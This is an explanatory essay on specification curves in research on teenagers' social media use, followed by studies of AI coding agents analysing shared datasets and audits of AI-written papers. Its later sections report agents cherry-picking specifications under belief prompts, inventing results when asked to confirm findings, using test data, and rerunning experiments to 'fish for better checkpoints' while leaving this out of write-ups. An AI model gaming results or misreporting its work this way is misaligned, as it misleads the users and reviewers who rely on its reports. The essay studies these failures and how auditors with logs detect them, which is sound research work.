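Dividing teenagers at the median into heavier and lighter users shows the practical difference between these numbers. If both technology use and well-being follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.035 means that 51% of the heavier users have below-average well-being, compared with 49% of the lighter users. With a correlation of −0.20, the figures are 56% and 44%. The second gap is big enough for parents to care about, if social media is the cause.

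A modest correlation can go with a large difference between the extremes. Haidt cites Yvonne Kelly and colleagues' analysis of the British survey, in which girls who used social media for five or more hours a day were about three times as likely to have serious depressive symptoms as girls who did not use it. For boys, the rate was roughly double. Most teenagers are not at either extreme, so such gaps affect the overall correlation less than one might expect.

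Orben and Przybylski replied in the same journal and compared technology use with listening to music. In Monitoring the Future, music had a median association with well-being of −0.18, about thirty times as large as the one for technology use. Few people would conclude that music makes teenagers miserable, since sad teenagers may well listen to more of it. Sad teenagers could also use more social media, and the reanalysis does not rule this out. This argument is about cause, so it does not defend the claim that the association is tiny.

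The two sides now disagree less about the size of the association. Haidt points out that a 2020 review by Orben put the correlation between social media use and well-being between −0.10 and −0.15 for boys and girls together. He thinks the correlation with poor mental health is between 0.15 and 0.20 for girls.

Researchers still disagree about harm. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, present seven lines of evidence and argue that the damage is large enough to show up in whole populations. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) defend a later multiverse analysis against critics who accused them of "blending" different years, ages, countries and technologies, which might dilute a recent harmful effect. They reply that they did not combine the years as the critics describe.

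### Choices that do not belong in one curve

Some analytic choices are not interchangeable, and putting their results on the same curve can produce a wrong answer. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older. Among children of the same age, shoe size should make no difference. An analyst who treats age as an optional control gets a correct result with it and a misleading one without it, and would wrongly conclude from their median that big feet help children read slightly better.

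Semken and Rossell simulated this problem with 1,000 people and no direct effect of a treatment x on an outcome y. A third variable, z, was related to both:

z = x + noise

y = z + noise

The estimated effect is about 0 when an analysis controls for z and about 1 when it doesn't. The median estimate is 0.5, which was significant in the specification curve test in all 100 simulations. More data would not have helped, because half the analyses were wrong in the same way.

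Their remedy is to weight the analyses by how well they fit the data, while penalising unnecessary variables. Each analysis s gets a score called the EBIC, where lower is better, and its weight is

weight(s) = exp(−EBIC(s)/2) / (sum of exp(−EBIC/2) over all analyses).

An analysis that scores 10 points lower than another gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight. In the simulation, nearly all the weight went to the analysis with z, and the false positives disappeared. Semken and Rossell also report separate results for each activity and each measure of well-being. In the first American survey, they found that teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times non-users' odds of having thought about suicide, but they found no such link for heavy television viewing.

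But an analyst can't learn from fit what kind of variable z is. The two equations would be just as true, and the data would look the same, if x were social media use, z were lost sleep and y were depression. Social media would then cause depression by keeping teenagers awake, and its total effect would be 1, the answer that the weighting rejects. Only knowledge from outside the data, such as whether children's feet can change their age, can show which analysis is right. Semken and Rossell agree that no method of combining results can replace theory.

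The British survey has the same difficulty. Without controls, Orben's median association was −0.068, and with them it was −0.005. The controls included household income, which probably affects both screen use and well-being, so an analyst should adjust for it. They also included closeness to parents and attitudes to school. If heavy screen use damages these, controlling for them removes part of the harm that the analyst is looking for. The overall median of −0.032 lies about halfway between the two results, and answers neither the question with controls nor the question without them. (Part of the gap may also come from missing answers, since the median number of teenagers fell from 11,018 to 6,566 when Orben added the controls.)

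In 2021 Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed rules for such cases. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman summarise and criticise them in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* Under their rules, Del Giudice and Gangestad allow options in the same multiverse only if there is good reason to think them equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. Two reasonable cut-offs for excluding careless answers might qualify. Including and omitting age in the shoe-size example would not be equivalent, so the analyst should include it. When nobody knows whether two options are equivalent, as with closeness to parents, the analyst should draw a separate curve for each.

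Rohrer and colleagues accept the distinction but doubt that it will settle many arguments. Social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so they may need many separate curves. A researcher could also decide that two options are equivalent because that gives a better result. Still, unclear questions can make findings look much less stable than they are. Rohrer and colleagues describe how Katrin Auspurg (2025) re-examined a set of multiverse analyses in political science whose results varied widely. Once she specified the exact question, many of the analyses no longer made sense, and those analyses had produced most of the variation. The same has happened when many teams analysed one dataset.

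### What the curve can reveal

A specification curve can show whether a published result is typical. Orben marked the analytical choices from Twenge and colleagues' 2017 paper on her curves for Monitoring the Future, leaving out controls because the paper's were hard to reproduce. The social media analysis was at the 12th percentile, so about seven in eight alternative analyses gave a less negative association. The two television analyses were at the 15th and 16th percentiles, and the analysis of reading news online was at the 55th.

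Three of the four results are towards the negative end, though none is at the very edge. All three use the same unusual measure of well-being, which combined questions from different scales, so they are not independent signs of selection. The percentiles show that other reasonable measures would usually have made technology look less harmful, but not whether Twenge and colleagues chose this one for its results.

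A specification curve can also support a conclusion. In a 2017 study, Julia Rohrer and colleagues found that birth order had no significant effect on almost all the personality traits they examined in the vast majority of analyses. Their curves show which analyses someone would have to pick to claim otherwise.

The curve can't reveal an error that all the analyses share. All of Orben's analyses fitted a straight line, as she acknowledges. A straight line can't show a pattern in which moderate users do as well as non-users and only heavy users do worse, which Haidt says many studies have found. None of the 372 analyses of the first American survey adjusted for sex or school year, although Semken and Rossell found that both were strongly related to suicidal thoughts. All the analyses also compared teenagers at a single point in time, so they can't show whether screen use or unhappiness came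 first. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to make the same point about the other side of the debate, where analyses that ignore the same outside influences can all give the same misleading answer.

Researchers can also slant the list of analyses, even without meaning to. The British survey had 25 questions for carers and 24 for teenagers, and each extra question doubles the number of possible selections. As a result, two thirds of the 604 million analyses use the carers' answers, which showed no association. Orben's sample of 20,004 analyses avoided this imbalance by using the two sources almost equally. Either way, the median depends on how many versions of each analysis are included, and including more versions of an analysis does not make its result more likely to be true. Rohrer and colleagues add that researchers can leave a whole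 multiverse analysis out of a paper if it doesn't support their conclusion.

Recent work on the method concentrates on how to draw up the list of analysis options. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, offer a guide for researchers in different disciplines, many of whose choices are defensible but have little theory behind them. Because an analyst can still add or drop options selectively, *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) gives a procedure for collecting them from a group of researchers, and tests it on an international study of how quickly people recognise related words. Crowdsourcing makes it harder for one person to bias the list, but it would not have helped with the straight lines or the missing controls if everyone in the crowd analysed surveys in the same way.

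## AI agents on one immigration dataset: how a stated belief changes the result

Researchers can find out how much an answer depends on the analyst by giving the same data to many independent teams and letting each choose its own analysis. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

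In a larger 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. All the teams used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in dozens of countries whether the government should provide such things as jobs, health care and housing. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that only eight of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's tests that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in these conclusions, so teams with similar results could interpret them differently.

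George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the study in 2026 and found that teams opposed to immigration tended to conclude that it lowers support for welfare, while teams in favour of it tended to conclude the opposite. Opponents more often measured immigration by its *stock*, the share of residents born abroad, and used fewer countries and a single survey question. Supporters more often used the *flow*, meaning recent net migration, with more countries or a combined score for several questions.

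It is less clear how strongly analysts' beliefs are linked to their results. Alizadeh and colleagues sorted the teams by their views on immigration policy and compared the most restrictive third with the middle third. The average estimates were −0.013 and −0.001 standard deviations, a small difference in the expected direction, and two of the 24 teams in each group concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Comparing the two extremes might show a larger difference. But *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites both the referee study and the original immigration study as finding no strong association between beliefs and results.

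Even a strong association between researchers' politics and their results would not prove that their beliefs caused the results, because researchers with different politics may also differ in training or discipline. Experimenters cannot randomly assign political views to human researchers. They can, however, change the stated belief of an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code and uses the output to choose its next step) while keeping everything else the same.

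### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, ran this experiment on the immigration data. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents received a short description of a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and thinks that immigration undermines support for welfare. Another twenty received the opposite description. The instructions told all of them to analyse the data rigorously and told none of them to find a particular result. Each run then went through the same steps:

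1. The agent fitted ten statistical models, varying such things as the survey question, the measure of immigration, the countries and the control variables.
2. It reviewed the results, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more. It repeated this until it had completed ten rounds and 100 models.
3. It chose one of the 100 as its main finding.
4. A second agent checked the code for that finding and repaired faulty statistical tests where necessary. A third, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, rejected the analysis if it still contained a serious error.

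The agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Among the analyses that passed, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap between the two sides among 42 human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it (using unrounded figures).

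The comparison between the human teams and the AI agents is loose. Miao and colleagues counted a human team as anti-immigration if it had expressed strong belief that immigration erodes support for welfare, and as pro-immigration if its belief was weak. But a researcher can welcome immigration and still expect it to have that effect. The agents, by contrast, received a political position and an expectation about the evidence together.

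The agents differed far more than the human teams in statistical significance. The average gap in Z-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. Since the agents' gap in the estimates themselves was smaller than the human one, they must usually have reported much smaller standard errors. Those small standard errors call for some caution, because immigration varies only between about 107 combinations of country and survey year. The 152,000 people surveyed therefore provide much less information about its effect than 152,000 independent observations would.

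Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among those 107 combinations, so that any remaining link between immigration and attitudes to welfare was accidental. The two groups still reported opposite results, with a gap of 0.8 points, or 40% of the gap in the real data. Since the shuffled data contained no real effect, the agents' choices must have produced this gap.

The gap also persisted when OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the analysis with GPT-5.4, and again when Miao and colleagues told all the agents to measure immigration by its stock and to combine the survey questions into one score. Opposite beliefs also produced different results on three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

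### What the agents tried and what they reported

Researchers usually see only the final analysis from human teams. The agents' logs contain all 100 models from each run, so Miao and colleagues could see when the two sides began to diverge.

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same average results on all four questions. A gap opened over the next nine rounds, as the agents looked at their results and decided what to try next. Each agent then picked one model to report, and its result tended to suit the agent's belief better than that of the average model from the tenth round. Both the nine rounds and the choice of model contributed substantially to the final gap on every question.

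The growing gap across rounds is a case of Gelman and Loken's forking paths. In one example from the logs, two agents fitted nearly identical simple models and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded its estimates as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that its model "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself at other times. This objection is sensible, and the anti-immigration agent could have raised it too. However, across all the agents' analyses, those that compared each country only with itself were somewhat less likely to find that immigration raises support.

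To see which choices mattered, Miao and colleagues pooled the models from both sides with those from 20 neutral agents and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most. With other choices held equal, using the stock cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using the flow multiplied them by about five. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. More generally, each side tended to explore the options that favoured its own conclusion.

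A program trained on descriptions of these analyses could predict whether a result was positive or negative without seeing it. Given a random pair of analyses, one with a positive result and one with a negative result, it would rate the positive one as more likely to be positive 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, since near-copies from the same agent could appear in both the training and test data. Still, an analyst who wants a particular answer to this question could largely get it by knowing which options to choose.

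### What reviewers could see

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports on the four questions, or 86%, and the pass rates of the opposing sides did not differ significantly. Miao and colleagues also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the reports, three people per report. At least two of the three passed the report in 31 cases, or 78%. These reviewers did not know that an AI agent had done the analysis or what belief it had received.

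Both kinds of reviewer read a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as in a typical published article. They were told to look for serious errors and not to fail an analysis merely because they would have chosen differently. Neither saw the 99 models the agent left out. Reviewers working this way can catch a bad model, but they can't tell whether the agent chose a sound one because of the result it gave.

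The results don't show that AI review can replace human review even for ordinary errors. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. If it passed 86% of them and the humans passed 78%, with no connection between their verdicts, they would be expected to agree on

0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 70%.

There is little sign that the AI reviewer and the human reviewers objected to the same analyses. Miao and colleagues call the agreement between them moderate, based on an index designed for cases where most reports pass. The human verdicts are stronger evidence that most of the reports were acceptable, although individual reviewers often disagreed with one another.

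### When belief made little difference

In a larger experiment of 4,946 runs, Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief made only a modest difference. They used four language models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on three datasets. These were the football referee data, data from a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have political views that fit their ideology better.

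The task had five framings. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. In the fourth, the agent was instructed to search for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis, and in the fifth, to put finding support above everything else.

The headline result compares agents told to doubt the hypothesis with agents given the strongest instruction to support it. The share of runs that called the hypothesis supported differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The difference was much smaller between agents that doubted the hypothesis and agents that believed it but had no instruction to support it. On two of the datasets, both of these groups had p-values nearly indistinguishable from those of neutral agents, while an instruction to find support clearly lowered the p-values. On the election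 data, the p-values were widely scattered under all five framings.

A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 67% of them. It rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest instruction and 23% of the neutral runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate was 3% for believers and 48% under the strongest instruction. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between the framings but did not eliminate them. Unlike the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment, this auditor could see when an agent had searched through many specifications.

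Several differences between the studies likely explain why belief mattered less here. Bertran and colleagues did not require agents to fit 100 models, revise them over ten rounds and then pick one. They told believers to expect confirmation but also to be open about how strong it was. Miao and colleagues told agents to approach the evidence from their assigned perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings mattered. They also reminded agents of that perspective at the start of every round. This was a stronger treatment than mentioning a belief once, even though the researchers never asked for a particular result.

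Bertran and colleagues also fixed in advance the exact quantity every agent had to estimate, which left the agents less freedom to choose. This can't be the whole explanation, since Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity in much the same way and still found a gap.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against a general effect of belief, because they used the same immigration survey. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each for every version of the instructions. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, ran as many analyses as it chose, and decided whether the hypothesis was supported. With neutral instructions, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with an average of 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams.

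In one version, the agent was told that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it therefore favoured tougher laws. The average estimate for both agents went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a negligible change away from the stated belief. Claude Code tended to add countries and Codex tended to use more elaborate models, but neither made the choices that distinguish anti-immigration researchers from neutral ones.

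Claude Code called the hypothesis supported in two of 20 runs without the stated belief and five of 20 with it. Codex did so in three of 20 and four of 20. With so few runs, differences of this size could easily be chance, but the experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. For Claude Code, the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the share of "supported" verdicts to a rise of more than 30 percentage points.

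In another version, the agent had to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed only a little, with the share of significant negative results rising from 19% to 26%. But the number of runs in which it called the hypothesis supported rose from two to 18. For Codex, that number rose from three to five.

Alizadeh and colleagues think Claude Code reached these verdicts mainly by avoiding a decision rule, such as requiring significant negative results on at least four of the six survey questions. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained such a rule. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the other 12 led to a verdict of support.

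Missing rules explain only part of this result. Of the 20 runs, 18 found support and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found support too. Under neutral instructions, no run with a rule did. Writing the rule into the plan therefore gave little protection. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, down from ten, so several agents probably wrote one and then ignored it. A reader could catch this by comparing the plan with the conclusion, whereas a specification curve of the estimates would have looked nearly normal.

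In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) separated interpretation from the choice of analysis by giving a language model finished summaries of results. When they asked for extremely harsh criticism, 29 of 30 responses cast unwarranted doubt on a real effect. When they asked for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 responses misrepresented it. Most of these wrongly treated the study as good evidence of no effect, even though the request was for signs of an effect.

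Another AI model scored the responses, and its labels may not be fully reliable. It marked nearly all the responses in both groups as having changed the factual claim and also as having changed only the tone, and these two labels are hard to reconcile. On data where a third factor explained the apparent effect, it found no factual errors in 120 responses, however the request was worded.

### Direct requests for a better result

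Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether users could push Claude Code and Codex into exaggerating. They used data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary instructions and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When the request was less direct, the agents searched systematically through many specifications and reported larger estimates, especially where the original study's design left more choices open.

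An agent's refusal to cheat when asked openly is weak evidence of what it will do when the same request sounds like good practice. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) similarly found that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another.

Pressure to confirm a result can also lead agents to make up results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex had to rerun published analyses, but could not complete some of them. Under neutral instructions, they correctly reported this. When the researchers asked them to confirm the published findings, both agents invented plausible results, using numbers from the original article to fill the gaps. This is fabrication rather than cherry-picking, because the numbers are false. Someone acting in good faith, such as a journal editor, could give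 such an instruction by asking an agent to "verify" a result.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table puts the three experiments on belief side by side. The "instruction" column refers to instructions to favour the hypothesis.

| Experiment | Stated belief | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Reported effects 2.0 points apart for opposite beliefs | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest difference in how often agents found support | Support 34 to 66 points more common than among doubters |
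| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | Support in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2 | Support in 18 of 20 runs |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex | Support in 4 of 20 runs, up from 3 | Support in 5 of 20 runs |

Differences between the language models may explain some of the disagreement. Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models than Miao and colleagues did and gave them more time to reason, which may make them less easily swayed by a belief. But Miao and colleagues found a gap with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Code and Codex also responded differently to the same instruction, so a result for one agent may not hold for another.

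The number of models alone can't explain the gap either. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code fitted 53 models per run, and belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. It wrote a plan before starting, although it then ran 2.6 times as many analyses as the plan implied. Agents in the other experiment instead had to revise their approach nine times in light of their results, with a reminder of their perspective each time. The gap was close to zero before the first revision, so repeated revision seems to matter a good deal.

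The experiments also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide whether an agent had chosen a favourable one to emphasise. Miao and colleagues looked at the one result each agent chose. They also compared two opposite beliefs, which should give a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. These differences only partly reconcile the studies, because Miao and colleagues also found a gap in the averages by the tenth round.

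Most plausibly, a belief mentioned once has a small effect on a careful agent, and the effect grows when the agent must keep revising its work with that belief in mind and then choose one result. Researchers could test this with little effort by repeating Miao and colleagues' experiment without the reminders, and with one, three or ten rounds. An explicit instruction to favour one answer can have a much larger effect, but this depends on the agent and the wording of the request.

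There is little evidence that agents favour a particular answer when nobody has suggested one. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents neutral instructions, most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and the agents concluded that the hypothesis was supported in only five of 40 runs. This was a fairly easy test, because the published study behind the task had also found no effect and the agents could search the web.

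Neutral agents still disagree with one another. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses, and found that the agents differed substantially in how they measured the same thing. The spread of agents' answers is also not necessarily a good guide to what people would do. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat a study that 164 human teams had already done, and the AI results were distributed differently from the human ones.

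Such variation becomes cherry-picking only if someone chooses among the answers. At $1.68 a run, a user could start 20 neutral agents for about $34, keep the most convenient report and delete the rest. No agent would have done anything wrong, so the log of the remaining run would show no problem.

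## Auditing AI-written research papers: what logs reveal that the paper hides

An agent's log can show selection within the run it records, but not other runs that a user has deleted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides a log into what the agent received, each step it took and what it produced. A finished paper contains only a small part of that record.

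Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that use language models to carry out a whole machine learning project and write the paper. Agent Laboratory is meant to assist human researchers but can also run without them. The AI Scientist v2 works alone and explores a branching tree of experiments. One of its papers had passed peer review at a conference workshop. Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems selected favourable results and whether an auditor could detect this.

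### A task that no model had seen

Luo and colleagues invented a task to test whether a system tends to choose easy datasets. Language models are trained on text about most well-known datasets, so with those datasets a system might reproduce memorized answers or choose one because it is popular, and either would confound the test.

Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, the right answer might be "accept" only if the row contains exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The AI system has to design a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. The researchers can make the task harder by adding conditions to the rule, using more kinds of symbols or lengthening the rows.

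The examples are split into three sets, as is usual in machine learning. The program learns from the training set, the researcher compares versions of the program on the validation set, and the test set is for one final measurement. If the researcher compares versions on the test set and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena.

### Choosing benchmarks, measures and data

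In the first experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. Luo and colleagues gave the datasets meaningless names and listed them in random order. They also showed a made-up previous best score for each dataset, with higher scores for easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the earlier scores, it did so 80% of the time. Random choice would almost never do this. Taking the first four is a poor way to choose, but it favours neither easy nor hard datasets when the list is in random order.

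The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only about a third of its plans. When it could see the earlier scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Readers of the resulting papers would see high accuracy and might not realise how easy the problems were. However, the system chose before running any experiments, so it can't have selected among its own results. Luo and colleagues had also told it to justify its choice by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which practically encouraged it to choose easy ones.

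The next experiment offered two equally reasonable measures of success. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours:

weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢ × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) / Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes, or colours, in row i. By mislabelling some of the most varied rows in the test set, the researchers could lower either score more than the other. A system that selected favourable results would tend to report only the measure they had left higher.

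Neither system showed a clear tendency to do this. Agent Laboratory reported only one of the two measures in 23 of 40 runs, the favourable one in 13 and the unfavourable one in 10. The order of the measures in the instructions mattered more. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, the system always reported that one alone. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used some other measure without a good explanation.

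Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on the test data by giving 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. The code and logs showed that it had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, rather than training on the test data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. Neither of those two papers disclosed this, and some of the AI Scientist's papers didn't either. The scores may have been correct for the data the systems used, but readers would think they came from the full test set.

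### Swapping the test scores

Both systems run several experiments and then use a language model to choose which one to develop further or report. To find out whether test scores influence this choice, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects. The first experiment in each project had the best training, validation and test scores, the second had the next best, and so on. Each system chose among the five experiments ten times per project, or 200 times in all.

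The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and the one with the worst had the best. A system that ignored test scores would make much the same choices as before.

A researcher can give an AI system different figures and see what it reports, whereas nobody could check what the director in the library example would have reported if the loan figures had been different.

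| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the fifth experiment under the original scores, but chose it about half the time after the swap. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, but still far more than chance would explain.

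Once test scores have influenced the choice of experiment, the winner's score is no longer a fair estimate of how it would do on new data. This is true even if the systems had a good reason for the choice. A good validation score with a poor test score suggests a fault, and a careful researcher might well avoid such an experiment. The swap experiment doesn't show how much this selection inflates scores in real papers. The effect is probably smaller there, because validation and test scores usually agree much better than they did after the swap.

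### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues studied four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, training on test data, misusing measures, and selecting after seeing test results. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They had to add some flaws by hand because the systems had rarely or never produced them. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited the projects. It received the task, the finished paper and a list of warning signs, and answered yes or no to whether the flaw was present. In a second condition, it also received the logs and code.

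*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right, and random guessing would score 50% here. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound projects it flags.

| Flaw | Paper only: accuracy | Hits | False alarms | With logs and code: accuracy | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
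| Training on test data | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the results | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Luo and colleagues also report F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

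The auditor with logs detected selection made after the results were known with an F1 of 0.69 (67 hits, 27 false alarms and 33 misses), compared with 0.41 with the paper alone. Across all four flaws, F1 rose from 0.48 with the paper alone to 0.75 with logs.

So an auditor with only the paper did about as well as random guessing. This is unsurprising for selection, because a paper that describes one experiment can read the same whether the system ran one or fifty. The human reviewers in the immigration experiment also saw only the chosen analysis, and they passed most of the belief-driven reports.

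The list of warning signs probably made the auditor's job easier. For selection, it included a test score well above the training and validation scores. A system that picked the luckiest of several similar experiments might not leave such a gap. But the published instructions for detecting selection end with a question about data leakage, which is a different flaw. If the auditor received that wording, correcting the question might improve its results.

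### What this means for 1,000 papers

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-written papers, 100 of which report a result selected for its test score, and the auditor's error rates stay the same.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Selected results caught | 32 | 67 |
| Selected results missed | 68 | 33 |
| Sound papers flagged | 225 | 243 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 22% |

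With the logs, the auditor catches twice as many flawed papers, but nearly four in five of its flags are still wrong. It would be right about 72% of the papers, while an editor who passed all 1,000 unread would be right about 90%. If 500 of the papers had the flaw instead of 100, the auditor with logs would catch 335 and wrongly flag 135, so 71% of its flags would be right. Nobody knows the true share of flawed papers. At these error rates, a flag is a reason for someone to read the log, but not to reject the paper.

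Error rates also depend heavily on how people use the auditor. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a newer AI auditor on scientific code. Telling it to judge one step of a program instead of the whole problem cut false alarms from 69% to 36%, but also cut hits from 88% to 73%. In a separate test on general code, reading each program eight times instead of once raised hits from 11% to 30%, and 16% of correct programs drew at least one false alarm. Reporting only the hit rate is therefore another way to select a flattering number.

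Dong also tried an ordinary program that checks whether the numbers in a report match the results file and the log. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch and none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A cherry-picked number would also pass the program's check, because it comes from one of the runs.

### Newer agents

Luo and colleagues studied systems that used language models now well out of date. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of two much stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

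Fable 5 and Sol both struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Without the gains from reruns, Fable 5's method was no improvement. Sol's method, after adjusting for its slower training, achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but they had to check every result themselves. This was a single task, so it can't show how often such models behave this way.

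A larger audit found many problems but little recorded selection. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents each write papers on 15 open problems proposed by scientists. An AI judge with access to the papers, code and logs failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity. The most common faults were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not completed (68). In 23 papers, the agent had used data during development that it should have kept for the final test, much like the fault that the score swap exposed.

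Some newer agents did much better. Of the 15 papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11 passed, while six of the nine agents had no passing papers. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so its grades may have been biased towards its own papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 papers with a judge based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The second judge passed twice as many of them as the first but ranked the groups of agents in the same order, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate.

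Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed the original verdicts item by item. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether paper and code agreed, but only 5% of the checks for selective reporting. The lower rate may mean that these agents seldom selected results, but it may also reflect missing evidence, since 128 of the 135 papers came without adequate files or records. The required records included plans written before the evaluation and lists of attempted work, and without those a judge would often be unable to detect selection.

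Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers by hand and found 53 that the records did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one pattern, an agent reported the result of a single run as the average of several. That could be cherry-picking or carelessness, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

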